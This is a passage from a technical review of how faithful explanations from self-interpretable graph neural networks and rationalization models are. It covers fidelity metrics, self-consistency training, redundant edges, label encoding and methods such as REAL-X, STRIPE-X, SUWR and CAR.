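| Metric | Red-blue-green-violet | MNISTsp |
|---|---|---|
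| Fid− | 1% | 1–22% |
| RFid− | 0–1% | 1–15% |
| Complement swap | 76–93% | 35–86% |
| Counterfactual fidelity | 13–57% | 7–93% |
| EST | 1% | 1–7% |

The complement swap rejected most of these sufficient explanations, so its 99% on the unfaithful digits is much less impressive than it looks. An example from the coloured graphs shows why. Suppose the explanation is the four red nodes of the nine-node graph, and the new complement comes from a negative graph with 40 red and 30 blue nodes. The 40 red nodes are that graph's own explanation, so the swap leaves them out. The combined graph has four red and 30 blue nodes, which makes its correct label "positive". The model correctly changes its prediction, but the metric counts this against the explanation.

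EST still missed about half of the unfaithful explanations on the red-blue-green-violet data. For GSAT, raising the number of trials from 50 to 1,000 increased EST's rejection ratio to about 65%, while the other metrics gained little. The ratio probably rises slowly because each trial keeps about half of the nodes of each colour, so a large majority usually remains a majority. In the idealised model, a graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes fails about 1.8% of trials, so 50 trials have a 59% chance of finding a failure. With 70 red and 30 blue nodes, the chance is less than 2% even with 1,000 trials.

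Random sampling also almost never tests the explanation alone, because a trial would have to drop every other node. Fid− tests only that graph, so an auditor could add it to EST's sample. If the test fails, the auditor has a graph on which the prediction changes, but a pass means only that the sample contained no such graph.

The metrics also differed on explanations that look right. In the experiment with coloured corner patches, where the explanations showed only the digit, RFid− rejected none of SMGNN's explanations and 16% of GSAT's. EST rejected 51% and 54%, and Fid− rejected 51% and 45%. With ordinary training on the red-blue-green-violet data, EST rejected 59% of GSAT's explanations, Fid− 12% and RFid− 6%.

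### Altered graphs that the model has never seen

All these tests assume that a changed output reveals what the model relied on. This assumption can fail when deleting part of a graph produces something unlike the training data, because the model may then give an arbitrary answer. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with MUTAG, where the nitro group that serves as the explanation has two edges and whole molecules have far more. A model trained only on whole molecules may misclassify a nitro group on its own, even if it uses only that group to classify whole molecules.

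This is why RFid− and RFid+ delete only a few edges. To test this, Zheng and colleagues took the planted or known correct subgraphs, removed some of their edges and added irrelevant ones. They then measured the rank correlation between each metric and the number of edge edits. A perfect necessity metric would have a correlation of −1, since more damage should mean a lower score. With a graph convolutional network, a common type of GNN, Fid+ had a correlation of −0.19 on MUTAG and 0.23 on a synthetic dataset called Tree-Cycles. RFid+ had −1.00 and −0.99. It did about as well in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset. In the eighth, both metrics ranked the more damaged explanations higher.

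These correlations are less conclusive than they appear. They depend on the assumption that the model uses the correct subgraph, which is a judgement of plausibility. Zheng and colleagues also held the share of irrelevant edges fixed within each comparison, because they knew that fidelity metrics don't account for explanation size, so the test couldn't reveal the padding problem. RFid− accepted nearly all the degenerate explanations on the red-blue-green-violet data, even though its correlations here are almost perfect.

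Another approach is to make the model familiar with incomplete inputs. An earlier method for images, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the parts that an explanation marks as important and trains a new model on what remains. But the shape of the gap can reveal the label, just as a selector's choice can. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, which carry no such code. They delete at most a share β of the input in training and keep to the same limit in the test:

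number of deletions = smaller of (α × size of explanation) and (β × size of input)

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an explanation of 400 pixels in a 1,000-pixel image would lose 100 pixels instead of 200.

Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by adding increasing amounts of noise to good explanations and checking whether the metric ranked them correctly. F-Fidelity's advantage was clearest for one explanation method on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. The correlation for necessity, ideally −1, was 0.81 for Fid+, 0.99 for ROAR, 0.20 for RFid+ and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. In many other comparisons, RFid and F-Fidelity both ranked the explanations perfectly or almost perfectly. The main experiments covered images, time series and text, but not graphs.

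Applying F-Fidelity to two-stage GNNs raises two further problems. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the fine-tuned copy's selector may return different subgraphs from the selector under test. Random deletion can also change the correct label. If the nine-node graph loses two red nodes, most of the remaining nodes are blue, but fine-tuning would still use the label "negative". Azzolin and colleagues raise this objection to evaluators such as STRIPE-X, which also train on random selections.

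If people use the fine-tuned model itself, the tests no longer have to run on a copy. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this for text by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa on sentences with hidden words, so that hiding words in later tests does not produce an unfamiliar kind of input. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that sentences with hidden words were familiar input for the model.

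EST has no protection against unfamiliar graphs, so it can reject a faithful explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider a false alarm less harmful than trusting an unfaithful explanation. False alarms were rare on the coloured graphs and digits (1% to 7%), but there is no such figure for MUTAG or SST2P, where nobody knows exactly which parts are sufficient. Some of EST's rejections on MUTAG may come from fragments that no longer resemble molecules.

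### Explanations that contain too much

EST cannot detect unnecessary nodes and edges in an explanation, because adding them only makes the explanation more sufficient, so the whole graph always passes. Nec does penalise these additions, but it works by deleting edges, so it cannot score explanations made of isolated nodes.

F-Fidelity may offer a way to find the right explanation size. Zheng and colleagues consider an idealised case in which the most influential parts of the input are equally important and the explanation method ranks all parts correctly. They prove that the necessity score rises as the explanation grows to include these parts and eventually falls as it grows further. As in Nec, the score falls because, once the number of deletions reaches its limit, padding the explanation makes each deletion less likely to remove an influential part. A user could therefore plot the score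 against explanation size and look for the point where it stops rising.

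## Redundant edges and explanations that change on a second pass

Heavy penalties can shrink an explanation to a single irrelevant node. Light penalties leave in edges that the predictor doesn't need, called redundant edges. These edges rarely reduce accuracy, and they improve the results of sufficiency tests. Tai and colleagues report that on MUTAG, a graph attention network (GAT) trained without a size penalty gave bonds an average score of 0.89, and its predicted label changed for only 0.4% of molecules when it received the masked molecule instead of the whole one. SMGNN, which has a size penalty, gave an average score of 0.21, and its predicted label changed for 1.7%. GAT's explanations do better on this test, although they include most of each molecule and match the groups that chemists consider responsible less well (an AUC of 92%, against 98% for SMGNN).

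### Different seeds, different explanations

A random seed determines a network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training data. Two models that differ only in their seed usually reach similar accuracy, but Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that their explanations often differ. They trained ten models with different seeds for each of four types (GAT, CAL, SMGNN and GSAT). The datasets were BA-2Motifs, MUTAG and two sets of molecules, Benzene and 3MR, whose labels depend on a benzene ring and a three-atom ring, respectively.

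They traced the disagreement to size penalties that are too weak. The classification loss pushes up the scores of edges the predictor needs, whatever the seed. But when the penalty is weak, very little determines the scores of the other edges, so those scores depend on the training run.

Penalties tend to be weak for two reasons. Researchers usually choose the penalty weight by validation accuracy, which doesn't fall when an explanation has too many edges. The same weight applies to every graph in a dataset. If the evidence is one chlorine atom in some molecules and a chain of ten carbons in others, a weight low enough to keep the chain also allows redundant edges around the chlorine.

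Averaging the explanations of several models reduces the problem. Suppose five models score the N–O bonds of nitromethane at about 0.95, but score the C–N bond at 0.9, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, two of the models include the C–N bond in their explanations. The bond's average score is 0.46, so the averaged explanation leaves it out.

Tai and colleagues call this method Explanation Ensemble. They measure disagreement between seeds by structural Hamming distance (SHD). According to Papernotes' summary of *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, averaging lowered SMGNN's SHD from 10.4 to 5.0 on BA-2Motifs, from 16.1 to 8.6 on Benzene and from 12.7 to 6.2 on MUTAG. Some of this reduction would occur even if averaging brought the explanations no closer to the truth. If the errors of five models are independent, their average varies about 2.2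 times less than a single model does. The increase in AUC on Benzene, from 84% to 91%, is better evidence that averaging removed irrelevant edges.

However, AUC measures plausibility, and averaging makes faithfulness harder to define. None of the five predictors received the averaged subgraph, so it doesn't show what any one of them used. Averaging also doesn't remove a redundant edge that all the models include, and using five models takes about five times as much computation as using one.

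In *Consensus-Driven Distillation for Trustworthy Explanations in Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhou and colleagues address the ensemble's computational demands by training one model to reproduce the ensemble's consensus. Faithfulness tests such as Fid− need a single predictor, so they can be run on this model but not on an averaged explanation.

### Running the selector on its own output

Redundancy can also show up within one model. If a selector returns R for a graph G, we can give it R as a new input and see whether it returns R again. A selector that does is self-consistent:

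e(e(G)) = e(G)

With soft masks, the selector scores the edges of G, multiplies the messages by these scores and then scores the edges again. The usual measure of inconsistency is the average absolute difference between an edge's two scores.

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, argue that this property is closely tied to faithfulness and that models can train for it directly. They define a faithful explanation as one that gives the same prediction on its own as the whole graph does, f(R) = f(G). The usual training losses don't ask for this. If the selector is self-consistent and the predictor is closed, though, it follows as in the two-condition guarantee:

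f(R) = g(e(R)) = g(R) = f(G)

Tai and colleagues' project page also states that faithfulness implies self-consistency, which isn't true in general. Suppose the selector first returns the two N–O bonds and the C–N bond of nitromethane, then drops the C–N bond on the second pass. A predictor that only looks for a nitro group gives the same output both times, so the explanation is faithful by their definition even though the selector is not self-consistent. This doesn't undermine the training method, which only needs self-consistency to imply an unchanged prediction.

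### Training for self-consistency

The method starts with a model that has already been through ordinary training. It freezes the message-passing layers and fine-tunes the scoring network and the final classifier with an extra term in the loss:

L = usual loss + η × | R₁ − R₂ |

R₁ and R₂ are the masks from the two passes, and η is the weight of the new term. On BA-2Motifs, adding the term reduced the difference between SMGNN's two masks from 16.9% to 1.8%, according to Papernotes.

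The table shows results that Tai and colleagues published for two of the datasets. "Changed labels" is the share of graphs whose label changes when the model receives only the masked graph.

| Model | Benzene AUC | Benzene changed labels | MUTAG AUC | MUTAG changed labels | MUTAG average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN | 84.4% | 2.1% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 0.21 |
| SMGNN, new loss | 90.1% | 1.0% | 98.3% | 0.6% | 0.10 |
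| GSAT | 90.7% | 1.8% | 99.0% | 1.1% | 0.44 |
| GSAT, new loss | 92.8% | 0.7% | 99.4% | 0.2% | 0.47 |
| GAT | 83.5% | 2.1% | 91.7% | 0.4% | 0.89 |
| GAT, new loss | 85.1% | 0.8% | 81.8% | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| GAT, new loss and size penalty | 90.1% | 1.0% | 98.3% | 0.6% | 0.10 |

SMGNN and GSAT improved on plausibility and this form of sufficiency, and their explanations agreed more closely across seeds. On MUTAG, SHD fell from 12.7 to 2.5 for SMGNN and from 10.1 to 2.4 for GSAT. Averaging several fine-tuned models lowered it further, to 1.4 and 1.1 respectively.

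GAT's result on MUTAG shows how the new loss can fail. If every edge scores 1, the masked graph is the original graph, so the second pass gives the same scores as the first. The new term is then zero and no label can change, but the explanation is the whole molecule. GAT has no size penalty to prevent this, and its average score rose to 0.9999. The ten models' explanations were almost identical, with an SHD of only 0.04, but uninformative.

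Adding a size penalty solved the problem, but it also turned GAT into SMGNN, so the last row of the table is identical to the row for SMGNN with the new loss. CAL, which has no size penalty either, had an average score of 0.50 on MUTAG that hardly varied between runs. It had probably given almost every bond the same score.

Self-consistency training tends to move scores towards 0 or 1 because the sigmoid function is flat there. Suppose an edge's scores on the two passes may differ by at most 0.01. If the first score is 0.5, the second logit must fall within a range about 0.08 wide, but if the first score is 0.99, any logit above 3.9 is enough. The classification loss keeps the important edges near 1, while the size penalty moves the others towards 0 in SMGNN and towards r in GSAT, which may be why GSAT's average score on MUTAG didn't fall.

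Some of the improvement may also be possible without the new loss. On BA-2Motifs, Papernotes lists an increase in GSAT's AUC from 98.4% to 99.3%. But Tai and colleagues also got 99.3% from GSAT without the new loss, by lowering the weight of its ordinary penalty from 1 to 0.05.

### A stricter version from another group

*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also feeds the selector its own mask, but multiplies each new score by the edge's previous weight. An edge that scores 0.7 on every pass has a weight of 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. Weights can therefore never rise, and those of edges with middling scores shrink toward zero. The paper's consistency loss is also stricter. An edge that scores 0.7 twice adds nothing to Tai and colleagues' loss, but adds 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.21 to this one. The loss is zero only if every edge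 scores either 0 on the first pass or 1 on the second.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on GSAT with Spurious-Motif, where the base is a misleading clue in training. At b = 0.9, extra passes without retraining raised the explanation AUC from 72% to 80%, but accuracy stayed at 44%. Fine-tuning with the consistency loss helped more in some cases. With a different type of GNN at b = 0.7, it raised accuracy from 46% to 58%, although accuracy varied by about six points between runs. When they replaced the old mask with the new one instead of multiplying the two, the extra passes did not consistently help. The benefit seems to come from repeatedly suppressing weak edges rather than from the second pass itself.

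The method could make predictions for molecules much worse. On MolBACE, a dataset of possible enzyme inhibitors, GSAT's prediction AUC fell from 74% to 62% after fine-tuning, and from 76% to 61% with another type of GNN, though Cai and colleagues describe the losses on such datasets as small.

They also report a jump from 78% to 97% on the HIV drug data, but this is almost certainly an artefact. Only about 3% of the test molecules are active, so a model that always predicts "inactive" is 97% accurate. The later figures probably measure accuracy and the earlier one AUC.

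Cai and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution in which the mask is the same on every pass. Each mask can keep only a limited amount of information about the graph, so the final mask cannot contain more information about the label than the best single mask within that limit. A sufficiently flexible selector can repeat this best mask on every pass, so requiring consistency does not lower the best achievable result. But the proof counts all information about the label, however the subgraph conveys it, so the best mask could convey the label through a code.

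### Why the scores drift

The network's weights are the same on both passes, so the change in scores must come from the input. In May 2026, Tai and colleagues proposed that the mask weakens some of the messages that reach an edge's two nodes, which changes the nodes' vectors and therefore the edge's score.

The selector from the earlier worked example shows the effect. It scores a bond from the number of oxygen and hydrogen messages that reach its two atoms. On the second pass, each hydrogen's message to the carbon has a weight of 0.1, so the C–N bond's hydrogen entry falls from 3 to 0.3. Its oxygen entry falls only from 2 to 1.8 because the N–O bonds kept a weight of 0.9. The new logit is 0.44 × (3.6 − 0.3 − 1) = 1.01, which gives a score of 0.73.

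| Bond | First pass | Second pass | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| N–O (two of these) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| C–N | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| C–H (three of these) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The average change over the six bonds is 0.13. A threshold of 0.5 selects only the N–O bonds on the first pass and adds the C–N bond on the second.

Real models show a similar pattern. On BA-2Motifs, the edges of the planted shape keep their scores, while some of the other edges' scores change considerably. Tai and colleagues propose the latent-signal hypothesis to explain this. Under this hypothesis, some edges carry a positive signal that keeps the selector's score for them high, some carry a negative signal that keeps it low, and the rest carry no signal, so their score depends on what surrounds them.

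They tested it by training SMGNN on BA-2Motifs with increasing size penalties and comparing the change in each edge's score with the average change among neighbouring edges. If an edge depends on its surroundings, the two changes should be correlated. With light penalties, the correlation was higher for unimportant edges than for those of the planted shape. As the penalty grew, the correlation rose for the planted shape as well, and at a weight of 1 it could exceed the correlation for unimportant edges, but accuracy was only 81%. Tai and colleagues conclude that a very tight budget removes the stable signal even from edges that the predictor needs.

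The results fit the hypothesis, but there is a simpler explanation for the stable edges. They may keep their scores because their neighbours also score high, so the mask barely changes the messages around them. This happens to the N–O bonds in the worked example. It must also play a role on BA-2Motifs, where all nodes have the same features and edges differ only in their surroundings. Tai and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the three groups from how the scores behave and have not proved the cause.

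Their mathematical argument about budgets adds little support. It gives a total score K that is enough, with probability q, to cover all edges:

K ≥ (total of positive-signal scores) + (total of negative-signal scores) + (number of no-signal edges) × (their average score + ½√(q / (1 − q)))

The last term reserves part of the budget for edges whose scores may vary. For a probability of 90%, the square root is 3, so the formula sets aside at least 1.5 for every no-signal edge. Since no edge can score above 1, setting aside 1 would always be enough. The inequality is correct but too loose to show how a real model divides its budget.

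### Self-denoising

If irrelevant edges drift more than important ones, the drift can help to identify them. Self-denoising runs the selector twice and lowers each edge's score in proportion to how much it changed:

new score = max( 0, (1 − η × |m₁ − m₂|) × m₁ )

Here m₁ and m₂ are the edge's scores on the two passes, and η sets the strength of the correction. For the C–N bond and η = 1, the new score is (1 − 0.23) × 0.50, or 0.38. The N–O bonds' scores fall only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. The formula uses only the size of the change, not its direction, so it lowers the C–N bond's score even though the second pass raised it.

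The correction can also repair a wrong ranking. Suppose an irrelevant edge scores 0.85 on the first pass and 0.45 on the second, while an important edge scores 0.80 and then 0.78. With η = 0.5, the correction lowers the irrelevant edge's first score to 0.68 and the important edge's only to 0.79. If η is too large, the correction lowers the scores of important edges too much when they change slightly between passes. Tai and colleagues choose η by validation accuracy after briefly retraining the classifier, and find that 0.5 or 1 usually works.

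With the main type of GNN that Tai and colleagues used, self-denoising raised the explanation AUC in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. The largest gain was for GAT on Benzene, from 83.5% to 87.4%. Gains were small where the AUC was already around 99%, and GSAT's AUC on BA-2Motifs fell very slightly with two other types of GNN. Self-consistency training often did better than self-denoising, but it requires fine-tuning the model. Self-denoising needs only one additional pass, which adds about 4–6% to the computation. Applying it before averaging several models improved the results further.

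Whether the corrected explanation is faithful depends on what the predictor receives. If the predictor uses the original scores and the user sees the corrected ones, the user is no longer looking at the predictor's input. If the predictor also uses the corrected scores, its output can change. Tai and colleagues derive a limit on this change for models with two labels that average over random subgraphs:

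change in average prediction ≤ η × sum over edges of m₁ × |m₁ − m₂|

For nitromethane and η = 1, the limit is about 0.20, enough to turn a probability of 0.6 into 0.4. In most of the experiments, using the corrected scores with the original predictor changed accuracy only slightly. After the classifier was retrained for ten epochs, accuracy rose by up to eight points in 15 of the 16 cases. In the remaining case, GSAT on BA-2Motifs, it was already 100%. The models in the comparison weren't given extra training, so the retraining itself may account for part of the gain.

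CAL is an exception because it doesn't predict from R. Its final prediction comes from the head trained on swapped complements. After training, the complements are no longer swapped, so this head receives the whole graph, and redundant edges removed from the explanation can still affect the prediction. On BA-2Motifs, CAL's label changed for 17% of graphs when it received only the masked graph.

### A code that survives the second pass

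Failing the self-consistency test proves that a selector is unstable, because R is one of the graphs you can get by deleting parts of the complement. If the predictor is closed, passing the test guarantees that R alone gets the same prediction as G, which is what Fid− tests. But passing doesn't guarantee that the selector would return R for every graph between R and G, and it doesn't rule out label encoding.

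A graph from the red-blue-green-violet dataset might have three red nodes, four blue, one green and one violet. Blue nodes outnumber red ones, so the idealised model returns the violet node and predicts "positive". On the second pass, the selector receives only the violet node and, because it has to return something, returns that node again.

| Graph given to the model | Red | Blue | Selected node | Prediction |
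|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 3 | 4 | Violet | Positive |
| Violet node alone | 0 | 0 | Violet | Positive |
| Original graph without two blue nodes | 3 | 2 | Green | Negative |

The explanation is self-consistent and the added loss is zero, but the violet node doesn't explain why the graph is positive. The same is true of every one-node explanation from a selector that must return at least one node.

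Larger codes can also be self-consistent. The earlier code that returns a single node for a house and a linked pair for a five-node cycle becomes self-consistent if the selector also returns any input of one or two nodes unchanged. No graph in the data is that small, so this extra rule does not reduce accuracy, and self-consistency training would reward the selector for learning it. Deleting two blue nodes from the coloured graph does expose that graph's code, because the selector then has to count again.

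## Training methods meant to stop label encoding

Self-consistency training can reward label encoding because the selector still receives the whole graph and the predictor still trains only on the subgraphs it selects. The selector's choice of subgraph can therefore encode the label, and the predictor can learn to decode it. To prevent this, researchers have tried penalising evidence left in the unselected part of the input, training the predictor on other subsets, restricting the selector's input, and adding a second selector that works against the first. They developed most of these methods for text, images or tables. Azzolin and colleagues found codes in two-stage GNNs and offer a test for them, but no new training method.

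### Penalising evidence in the complement

When a selector encodes the label in an irrelevant node, all the real evidence stays in the complement. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses this to penalise codes in text models. It adds a third network, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector then minimises

L = CE(R) + λ × max( 0, CE(R) − CE(complement) + h ) + penalties on length and scattered words

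The max term is zero only if the complement predictor's loss exceeds the main predictor's loss by at least the margin h. With the green and violet code, both predictors are perfect, so both losses are zero and the term equals h. If the two labels are equally common and the complement contains no information about them, the complement predictor's loss is 0.69, and the term is zero for any small h.

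The complement predictor is trained to predict the correct label, so the selector can lower the penalty only by moving evidence into R. In CAL, by contrast, the head for the complement can ignore its input.

The paper combines this penalty with the introspective selector, which predicts the label first and then selects words. The table shows results for reviews of a beer's appearance, with about eight words selected from each. Another predictor measured how much evidence the unselected words contained.

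| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Lei and colleagues) | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Ordinary, with complement penalty | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Introspective | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Introspective, with complement penalty | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The introspective selector alone predicted almost as well as a classifier that read everything (87.1%), but it left nearly all the evidence in the words it didn't select. The penalty removed much of this evidence from the unselected words and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. For the review that compared a beer to swamp water, the selection now included words such as "cloudy" and "pretty gross". The unselected words still contained a good deal of evidence, since a predictor reached 73.6% accuracy from them, far above the 51% it gets from no words.

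The paper proves that a selection is optimal for this loss if it meets three conditions: R predicts the label as well as the full text does, the complement predicts it worse by the margin h, and R is short and continuous. The proof assumes that the predictors are powerful enough to use all the information they receive, and that such a selection exists. One may not exist for a molecule with two nitro groups, for example, because R would have to contain both and could exceed a tight size limit.

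The three conditions don't exclude every code. In the earlier coin-flip example, the selector uses c to decide which of a and b matters and returns only that one, so its choice passes on the value of c. The complement contains c and the irrelevant coin, which together give no information about the label. The predictor's loss is 0.33 and the complement predictor's is 0.69, so the penalty is zero for any margin up to 0.36. Puli and colleagues prove that two evaluation scores based on the complement, ROAR and a version of FRESH, give this code the best possible score.

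The same thing can happen in a graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes. A selector could return the 20 surplus red nodes, leaving an uninformative complement with 40 of each colour. The predictor then only has to learn that red means "negative". But 20 red nodes don't determine the label, because a graph that contains them could have any number of blue nodes.

The method adds one more network and trains the selector with a noisy gradient estimate. The paper tested it only on text, where it also improved classification of the relation between two words in a sentence.

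### Training the predictor on random subsets

A code is useful only if the predictor understands it. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced, therefore keeps the selector's choices out of the predictor's training. Each training step has two parts:

- The predictor learns to predict the label from a random subset of the features, which keeps each feature with probability 0.5.
- The selector learns to choose features from which this predictor gets the label right, with a penalty of λ for each feature it selects.

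The gradient from the second part updates only the selector. With enough data and capacity, the predictor learns the probability of each label given the selected values alone, because a random choice carries no information about the label. This is the content-only probability in Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives a two-feature example of how this affects a code. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum. The last two columns show the probability that each type of predictor assigns to the correct label.

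| Features | What the code shows | Label | Predictor trained with the selector | Predictor trained on random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | The first is 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | The second is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | The second is 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 0 | Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The code selects 0.75 features on average. With λ = 0.2 and joint training, its total loss is 0.15, compared with 0.40 for always showing both features, so training favours the code. With REAL-X's predictor, the code's cross-entropy is 0.87 and its total loss is 1.02. Always showing both features still has a total loss of 0.40, so training no longer favours the code.

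A heavier penalty can bring encoding back. With λ = 0.5, showing both features gives a loss of 1.00. The selector can lower the average loss to 0.85 by showing both features when the label is 0 or 2 and neither when it is 1. With no features, the predictor assigns label 1 a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of only 0.69. It also predicts label 1 in that case, so the model is always right. An empty selection now always means that the label is 1. The predictor never learned this convention, but the selector can use it because the predictor already defaults to label 1.

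Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation but trains the predictor jointly. On handwritten digits, REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with the evaluator trained on random pixels, while BASE-X's accuracy fell to 56.9% with that evaluator. On the synthetic tables where jointly trained methods often omitted the switch feature, REAL-X always selected it. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, with BASE-X next at 2.29. The ranking measures plausibility, but the evaluator's results indicate that the pixels REAL-X selected contained more evidence than those BASE-X selected.

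Despite these gains, REAL-X was four points less accurate on the digits than a network given every pixel. On the synthetic tables, up to 11% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 2% for BASE-X.

Later tests confirmed that REAL-X can still encode. Puli and colleagues let it select only one part of each image in a task where a patch of colour determined which of two animal pictures gave the label. REAL-X chose the relevant picture every time and omitted the colour, just like the coin-flip selector. It could not have shown both under that limit, but a user would not learn from the explanation that colour mattered.

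Applying REAL-X to graphs raises problems that do not arise with the tables and images Jethani and colleagues used. A special value marks each hidden pixel in an image, but a deleted node leaves no mark unless the designer adds one, so the predictor may be unable to distinguish a fragment from a small complete graph. Deleting nodes can also change the correct label, as in the counting tasks. If each of 100 nodes stays with probability 0.5, the predictor will almost never train on a single-node subgraph, although heavily penalised selectors often return one.

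### Scoring explanations for encoding

Jethani and colleagues call the evaluator trained on random subsets EVAL-X. A trained selector's score is the average log probability that EVAL-X assigns to the correct label from the selected values, so the highest possible score is 0.

Puli and colleagues prove that a selector with the best achievable EVAL-X score does not encode. The result says little about selectors with lower scores, and a limit on the number of features often puts the best score out of reach. Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

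STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × average I( label; whether the selector chooses this part | the part's values )

The mutual information is zero exactly when knowing the selector's choice adds nothing to what the values reveal. For the coin flips and α = 20, the value that Puli and colleagues used, the scores are:

| What the selector returns | EVAL-X | Mutual information | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, together with a or b | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
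| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| a or b, depending on c | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |

EVAL-X ranks the code above both non-encoding selectors that return one coin, but STRIPE-X ranks it last. Guessing without features also scores −0.69, so a STRIPE-X score below −0.69 shows encoding if the estimates are accurate.

Puli and colleagues prove that, for any encoding selector and any non-encoding one, STRIPE-X ranks the two correctly if the penalty weight α is large enough. The α required depends on the pair, so no fixed value works for all comparisons. Estimating the penalty also requires another classifier, which predicts whether the selector would choose a given part, and a large α magnifies this classifier's errors. STRIPE-X is so far only a way to evaluate selectors, because Puli and colleagues suggest training selectors to maximise it but leave this to future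 work.

Training against a score can also make the score unreliable. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations that encode the label but pass EVAL-X because they are built using the evaluator itself. On film reviews, ten-token explanations reached 83.7% accuracy with the evaluator, too high to be flagged as label encoding. A selector trained against a fixed evaluator could similarly learn to pick inputs on which the evaluator happens to give the desired answer.

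### Choosing without reading the rest

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector leaks no information about the label or the unselected features if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the selected values.

This condition is stricter than selector stability, which only concerns deletions from the complement. The selector that returned a carbon atom only when a molecule had no nitro group is stable, but it fails this condition, which requires the probability of returning the carbon to be the same whether or not the molecule has a nitro group.

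Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), meets the condition by revealing features in steps:

- Start with every feature hidden.
- Decide whether to stop, using only the features revealed so far.
- If not, choose what to reveal next, again using only those features.
- Never hide a feature again, and predict from whatever is visible at the end.

Suppose the label is the product of two features that are each 0 or 1. SUWR can reveal the first feature and, if it is 0, stop, because the product must be 0. If the first feature is 1, SUWR reveals the second. It reveals 1.5 features on average, and the user sees everything that influenced the choice of features.

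Oosterhuis and colleagues tested other methods for leakage on a dataset with five such pairs, where the label is the square of the sum of the products. They calculated the lowest error that a selector without leakage could achieve for each number of features. REAL-X, L2X, INVASE and TabNet all had errors below this limit, so all four must leak. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, whereas the step-by-step strategy needs 7.5 on average. SUWR's error was close to the limit but never below it.

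SUWR was also accurate on new data. On three synthetic tables with a switch feature, it always selected the switch. Its prediction AUCs of 81%, 82% and 90% were the highest, but only about two points above the next-best method. Its explanations are not necessarily plausible. In one example, it correctly classified an image of trousers from two small patches.

To keep its guarantee, SUWR must choose its first feature, or the probabilities of choosing each one, in the same way for every input. This works for a table with named columns or an image with fixed positions. But the nodes of a graph have no fixed order, so a selector that has read nothing cannot pick out a particular atom in a molecule. A graph version could start from a random node or let the selector read the bonds first, but in the second case the explanation would have to disclose the bonds too. Revealing one node at a time would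 also require many runs of the selector on a large graph.

### Adding an adversarial selector

A comma can serve as a code for "negative" only because no one tries to use commas in positive reviews. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, add a selector that does exactly this. Their method, CAR, trains three networks for each label. For "negative", they are:

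- a factual selector, which picks evidence for "negative" from negative reviews
- a counterfactual selector, which picks evidence for "negative" from positive reviews
- a discriminator, which receives a selection and estimates whether it came from the factual selector

Both selectors are trained to make the discriminator output "factual". If the factual selector picks commas, the counterfactual selector can pick commas too, and the discriminator can then only guess.

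Suppose the word "gross" occurs in 30% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones, while nearly every review has a comma. If the factual selector picks "gross" wherever it occurs, the counterfactual selector can pick it in only 5% of positive reviews. With equal numbers of negative and positive reviews, at least 30 of every 35 selections of "gross" are then factual, or 86%. If the factual selector instead picks commas in 30% of its reviews, the counterfactual selector can do the same, and the discriminator can then give a selected comma only a 50% chance of being factual. The factual selector therefore does better by picking words that are much more common in negative reviews than in positive ones.

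Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified setting in which words occur independently within each class and the selectors pick each word independently. These assumptions exclude many of the cases where a code is hard to detect, such as a review in which "terrible" describes the reviewer's day instead of the film. Their experiments used sentiment classification and compared the selections with human judgements, so they are mainly evidence that the selections look plausible to people.

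CAR also gives the user evidence for each label, including the wrong ones, like a list of pros and cons. This can be useful, but evidence for a label is not necessarily the reason the model predicted it.

Merlin-Arthur classifiers, named after a type of interactive proof, apply a similar idea to the predictor. One selector, Merlin, chooses features that support the correct label, while another, Morgana, chooses features that support a wrong one. The predictor, Arthur, can decline to answer. It is trained to answer correctly on nearly all of Merlin's selections and to rarely give a wrong answer on Morgana's.

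If both aims succeed, the convincing features must be informative. Take two equally common labels and let ε₁ be the share of positive graphs where Merlin fails. Let ε₂ be the share of negative graphs where Morgana convinces Arthur that the label is positive. If Morgana finds a convincing selection whenever there is one, then among all graphs that contain one, the share that are positive is at least

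(1 − ε₁) / (1 − ε₁ + ε₂)

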